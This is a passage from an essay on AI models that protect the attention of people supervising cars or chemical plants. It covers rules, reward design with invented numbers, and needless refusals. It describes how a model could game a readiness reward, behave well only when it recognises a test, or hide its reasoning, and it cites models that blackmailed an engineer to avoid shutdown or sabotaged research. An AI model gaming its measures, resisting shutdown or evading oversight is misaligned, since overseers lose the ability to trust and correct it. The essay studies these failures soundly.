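6. Fall silent at an alert, without a closing remark, and do not resume until she asks.
7. Decline absorbing work and entertainment while she is on watch, say why in a sentence, and offer to keep the work for later.

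The fifth rule is mainly a suspicion, because the anagrams in Bai and Feng's simulator were difficult as well as paid, but following it has little downside. The sixth goes against assistants' usual habit of ending on a friendly note, but "Good luck, tell me how it goes!" is one more thing to read while an alarm is sounding. Zoe's instructions contained several of these rules, but the app could not detect when the car needed the driver.

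How strictly an assistant should apply the seventh rule depends on how much warning the supervisor will get and how long she will have to act. The assistant should never play a film for her in a Level 2 car. In an approved Level 3 car, where the law allows it, the assistant could play one on the built-in display, which goes blank at a takeover request.

### The same request on and off duty

Suppose the chemical plant operator messages an app on her phone at 3:10 a.m.: "Dead quiet in here tonight. Can you help me do the seating plan for my sister's wedding? There are 90 guests, and half of them aren't speaking to each other." The app has no connection to the plant, but it infers from the hour and her wording that she may be on a night shift, so it asks whether she is on watch. She replies that she is, until six.

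"Then let's do it after six," the assistant replies. "A seating plan is hard to stop halfway through. If you're getting sleepy, I can ask you something short now and then." She says that would help. "Can you guess which reactor is running warmest without looking, and then check?" it asks. She guesses the second, finds that it is the third and starts to explain why. Then she types "alarm", and the assistant sends nothing until she writes again at twenty past six, when it asks which guests have to be kept apart.

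If she makes the same request from her sofa on a Saturday afternoon, nothing suggests that she is on duty, so the assistant starts on the seating plan without asking whether she is. It keeps going for an hour if she wants.

Asking the supervisor to guess first gives her a reason to compare the plant with what she expected. The operators Bainbridge described made the same comparison when they came in early. The app cannot check her answer, and she could reply without looking up. An assistant on the console could choose a better question and detect the alarm directly.

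Training examples need to include a request for help with a seating plan both from a supervisor on a night shift who must stay ready to intervene and from someone with no such duty. If the examples cover only the night shift, a model might learn to refuse seating plans, or anything people ask for at night.

### Choosing when to speak

A built-in assistant can speak during gaps in the work, which is when the pilots in Casner and Schooler's simulator daydreamed. It can also wait for signs that the supervisor's attention has lapsed, which worked better than random timing in St. John and Risser's experiment. Sensors are often wrong, so what the assistant says should do no harm if the supervisor was already paying attention.

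When an alarm stops, the assistant should discard any held messages that are out of date and keep the rest until the operator asks for them or a quiet period has passed. If it releases them all immediately, they could interrupt her while she is still checking that the repair has worked.

The start of a shift is a bad time for a scheduler to hand out chores, even though nothing has happened yet, because the operator has to find out what the process is doing. The end of the shift is no better if she has to brief the next operator. Often there will be no good time on watch, and the employer will have to pay for the paperwork separately.

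A phone app has no access to the roster or the alarms, so it should speak only when the user has written to it or has asked it to pose questions at intervals.

### Why ratings teach the wrong lesson

Developers often train assistants with reinforcement learning, which means scoring the model's answers and adjusting it to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores can come from users' ratings or from signs of engagement, such as how long people keep talking. Both kinds of score would probably be higher for the film than for the question about the reactors, because a busy hour on watch feels much better than an empty one.

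The harm from distracting a supervisor rarely shows up in user ratings. Suppose a supervised system has one critical failure every 10,000 hours, and a developer collects a million ratings from supervisors, each after ten minutes of an absorbing activity. Those sessions total about 167,000 hours and contain about 17 failures. If the activity doubles the chance of missing a failure, from 10 to 20 percent, it leads to fewer than two extra missed failures across the million sessions. A supervisor who has just had an accident is also unlikely to submit a rating.

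Small losses of readiness are just as hard for users to notice. Drivers in one Level 3 experiment preferred the friendlier voice, even though they knew less about the traffic when they used it.

Engagement is a worse signal, because it rewards the assistant for the time when the supervisor is not watching. Models may already encourage engagement. According to ForkLog, in tests with HumaneBench, which measures how well AI models protect people's wellbeing, models encouraged users to keep chatting after hours of conversation instead of suggesting a break. *Can AI Be Humane?*, an event page about the results, takes this as a hint that developers train models to maximise engagement. That is possible, but models could also learn the same habit from raters who like answers that end with an offer of more help.

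Models also tend to agree with people. Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 50 percent more often than humans did, according to the summary *Do you know the paper sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions* (2026). Those cases mostly involved personal conflicts, but a model may also agree with a supervisor who writes that she can easily follow a film while watching the reactors.

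### A reward that counts readiness

A better score would subtract the harm that users don't notice:

reward = U − λ × (F₁ − F₀)

U is how useful or enjoyable the response is to the user. F₁ is the chance that the supervisor would mishandle a failure, given what the assistant did, and F₀ is that chance if the assistant had done nothing. The weight λ sets how much a loss of readiness matters compared with usefulness.

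Two of the failure chances below, 0.118 for an idle supervisor and 0.088 for one with a light task, come from the earlier invented model. All the other numbers are invented for this section.

| Response to a request for a film | U | F₁ | Reward if λ = 1 | Reward if λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays the film | 0.6 | 0.300 | 0.42 | −0.31 |
| Offers a short question now and then | 0.2 | 0.088 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
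| Does nothing | 0 | 0.118 | 0 | 0 |

The film earns a higher reward than the short questions only when λ is below about 1.9. Somebody therefore has to set λ by deciding how bad a failure would be, and it should be far higher for a reactor than for an agent tidying a spreadsheet. When the supervisor is off duty, there is no failure to mishandle, so the penalty is zero and the film earns the highest reward. The same formula covers both versions of the wedding request.

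U can still come from users, but F₁ and F₀ have to come from experiments. Researchers would put people through simulated shifts with different assistants, or with none, and stage failures without announcing them. Some failures would need to begin mid-task, which most existing experiments avoided. The score should depend on how the failure ended, since a person can take over quickly and still respond badly.

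To tell 0.118 from 0.088 with the usual standards (an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, at the 5 percent significance level), they would need to stage about 1,600 failures with each assistant. At four failures per four-hour shift, that means 400 shifts each, and more if the same people come back, because their results are not independent. Four failures per shift is also unrealistically many, and people miss more when failures are rare. The film is much easier to assess, since about 75 failures in each condition would be enough to tell 0.300 from 0.118. Fairly few simulated shifts could therefore identify the worst activities, but showing that a light task does any good would take many more.

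Reinforcement learning needs many thousands of scored responses, far too many to test each on a person. Developers would have to train a second model on the results of the shifts to predict F₁ for new responses, then use its predictions as the penalty. That would make the training practical, but the assistant could learn to exploit errors in those predictions.

### How a model could game the measure

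Training favours whatever raises the score, whether or not it makes the supervisor readier to intervene. If the penalty for breaking the first rule applies only when the assistant knows that the user is on duty, a model can avoid it by never asking. The penalty must therefore depend on whether the user was actually on duty.

An assistant could also learn to exploit the timing of simulated failures. If they tend to come half an hour into a shift, it could fall silent just before then and chat freely the rest of the time. If the simulator contains only five faults, the assistant could drill people on those and leave them unprepared for others. To guard against this, researchers can vary when failures occur and keep some kinds out of training altogether.

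An assistant that asks a question every 20 seconds might score well in a four-hour experiment with paid participants, but a real operator would switch it off within a day or learn to answer without thinking. Only trials lasting weeks would reveal this, and researchers should count the people who stop using the assistant.

F₀ can also be manipulated. The assistant looks better if the supervisor would have done worse alone, so a model that supplies its own estimate of F₀ has an incentive to exaggerate how distracted she would be. Researchers should instead measure F₀ by withholding the assistant from randomly chosen people or during randomly chosen periods.

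The second model will also make errors, and the assistant will drift towards activities that the model wrongly rates as harmless. The remedy is to test the finished assistant on new people and retrain the model if they do worse than it predicted.

Finally, a model may behave well only because it recognises a test. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0 percent of one set of tests, but in about 8 percent once researchers partly suppressed its awareness of being tested, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Reading a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to catch this. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and recommends inspecting the model's internal activity directly.

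### Will the behaviour carry over to new jobs?

A developer can write thousands of training examples about drivers and plant operators, but the assistant will also work with lifeguards, anaesthetists and people supervising cranes. Anthropic faced a similar problem when its older models, in fictional scenarios, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, or sabotaged research. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of training out this behaviour.

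Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of a model behaving properly in scenarios much like those in the test. The rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also showed the model reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent. But training on cases like the test did little to improve results on a broader set of audits, so the test scores overstated how safe the model was.

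Training worked better with another dataset, in which the model advises users who face ethical dilemmas but never faces one itself. Three million tokens (the word fragments that models process) of this advice improved test scores as much as about 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the model also did better on the audits. Having Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's principles, as a final step, cut misbehaviour from 19 percent to about 1 percent.

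For a supervisor's assistant, the equivalent would be conversations about advice on attention. A shift manager might ask whether the night crew may watch films, or a lifeguard might ask whether she can revise for an exam between swimmers. A good answer would explain that the lifeguard may have under a minute to respond, that nobody will sound an alarm for her, and that a textbook is hard to look up from. A model that has learned those reasons could apply them to the crane.

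Training on documents about the intended behaviour also seems to help. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about their "Model Spec", a statement of how they should behave, before the usual training on examples. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values if their documents described different specs. The same thousand refusals to play a film could presumably teach one model that films are bad and another that people on watch need their attention for the job.

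Kutasov and colleagues also found that safety training consisting almost entirely of chat did not prepare Claude 4 well for tasks in which it used tools. Adding descriptions of tools to the training helped, even though the model never needed the tools. A car's assistant has tools such as a media player and a calendar, so its training should include descriptions of them. The models misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Carmakers like to give assistants their own names, so they should test them under those names.

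These methods may not transfer to protecting a supervisor's attention. A model that considers blackmail can easily see that it is wrong, but to see that offering a film is wrong, it must also notice that somebody is on duty. That depends partly on perception, which lessons in ethics may not improve. Kutasov and colleagues also do not claim that their methods would stop a model from gaming a badly designed reward. Lindsey is more pessimistic in general, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

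A developer can test whether an assistant has learned the reasons for protecting a supervisor's attention by keeping whole occupations out of the training data. If an assistant trained on examples from cars and chemical plants also protects a lifeguard's attention, it has probably learned to apply those reasons to new jobs. If it offers her a film while she is on duty, the developer has found the failure before it puts a swimmer at risk.

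### Developers' rules and existing tests

Several developers publish the principles they want their models to follow. Anthropic uses its constitution in training, and its content directly shapes Claude's behaviour, according to *Claude's new constitution*. OpenAI's Model Spec is a similar document. In September 2026, Microsoft published a 37-page draft, the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, meant to guide its models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The draft bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). Microsoft opened it to public consultation, so outsiders could propose additions.

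A general principle about respecting users' time or wellbeing would not be enough for a person on watch, because she may be enjoying herself and the person in danger may be a pedestrian who has never used the assistant. Rules that keep humans in control of AI don't cover someone supervising a reactor. A suitable clause might read: "If the user may have to intervene in something at short notice, do not offer or accept tasks that would make her slower to notice or worse at acting." This leaves the model to identify such tasks, which is why the training on reasons matters.

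HumaneBench comes closest to a ready-made test, because respect for attention is one of its eight principles. Rumage (2025), in *Are Chatbots Acting In Our Best Interest?*, reports that the benchmark's developers tested 15 models on 800 scenarios. His examples are personal, such as a teenager who asks about skipping meals or someone in a toxic relationship. Advice that suits those users can be wrong for a supervisor. Suggesting a break is good for someone who has chatted for three hours at home, but an operator cannot leave her console until somebody relieves her.

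Its method is worth copying, though. The developers also told the models to disregard the principles, and ten of the 15 then turned harmful, according to ForkLog. A carmaker could cause a similar effect with a milder instruction, such as "keep the driver entertained". Tests of a supervisor's assistant should include instructions like that, to check whether it still falls silent at an alert.

Testing should also use long conversations, since an assistant may refuse a request for a film at first but agree the fifth time. MIT Media Lab's *Whether AI supports mental health or encourages harm?* reports 48,540 multi-turn conversations between ten models and simulated users, which shows that testing on this scale is feasible. Simulated users can show what an assistant offers and when it stops talking, but measuring how a film affects a person's reaction to an alarm still requires people in simulated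 shifts.

Once such a test exists, improving the scores may be quick. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude, working on its own, trained other models and improved their scores on public benchmarks for ten kinds of failure without making them less capable. Most of the difficulty would then be in building a test on which higher scores mean that people are readier to act.

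### Paternalism, needless refusals and the other phone

Adults are entitled to decide how to handle their own boredom, and an assistant that polices their shifts would probably be hard to tolerate. Politecnico di Torino's *Digital attention heuristics*, a set of design guidelines based on a literature review, says that technology should adapt to the user's goals, values and context. On a quiet night, the operator's goal may well be to finish a personal task, such as a seating plan.

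The supervisor has agreed to watch the plant for people who cannot watch it themselves, and the assistant does not stop her from doing anything. It only declines to help with one thing for a few hours. If a lapse in attention would harm only the user, for instance by making her rerun an agent's work on her own spreadsheet, the assistant should mention the risk and then do as she asks.

The assistant should also usually believe what the supervisor tells it about the situation. If she says "The reactors are shut down for maintenance," that changes what she has to watch. The assistant should be more cautious about accepting "I can do both," because people tend to overestimate their own readiness, as drivers did in the Macquarie University study.

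Needless refusals are a bigger practical worry, since nearly everyone who asks for a film or a seating plan is off duty. Suppose 50 out of 10,000 such requests come from people on watch, and the assistant uses hints to flag 90 percent of them, but also flags 2 percent of everyone else. It would flag 45 people on watch and 199 who are not, so if it refused them all, more than four in five refusals would be mistakes. If it instead asked "Are you on watch?", those 199 people would lose only a few seconds. The assistant should therefore refuse only if the person says yes, or if the roster or the car already shows that they are on watch.

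A serious objection to refusing a film is that supervisors can pick up their phones instead, and people do. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of the supervisors who are refused a film watch one on another device, with a failure chance of 0.300, while the others stay idle, with a failure chance of 0.118. The average is 0.209. If nearly all of them would have accepted a spoken podcast, which gives a failure chance of 0.150, then offering the podcast is safer than a plain refusal. This example shows why an assistant should decline the film and suggest something less absorbing in the same reply.

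The same reasoning can excuse almost anything, because a company can always point to a worse app. It could defend offering films by saying that its customers would otherwise play games. It can test that claim by comparing what supervisors do after they get a film, a podcast or a refusal. A plain refusal may be safe enough in a control room without personal phones, but in a car the assistant will more often have to settle for offering the podcast.
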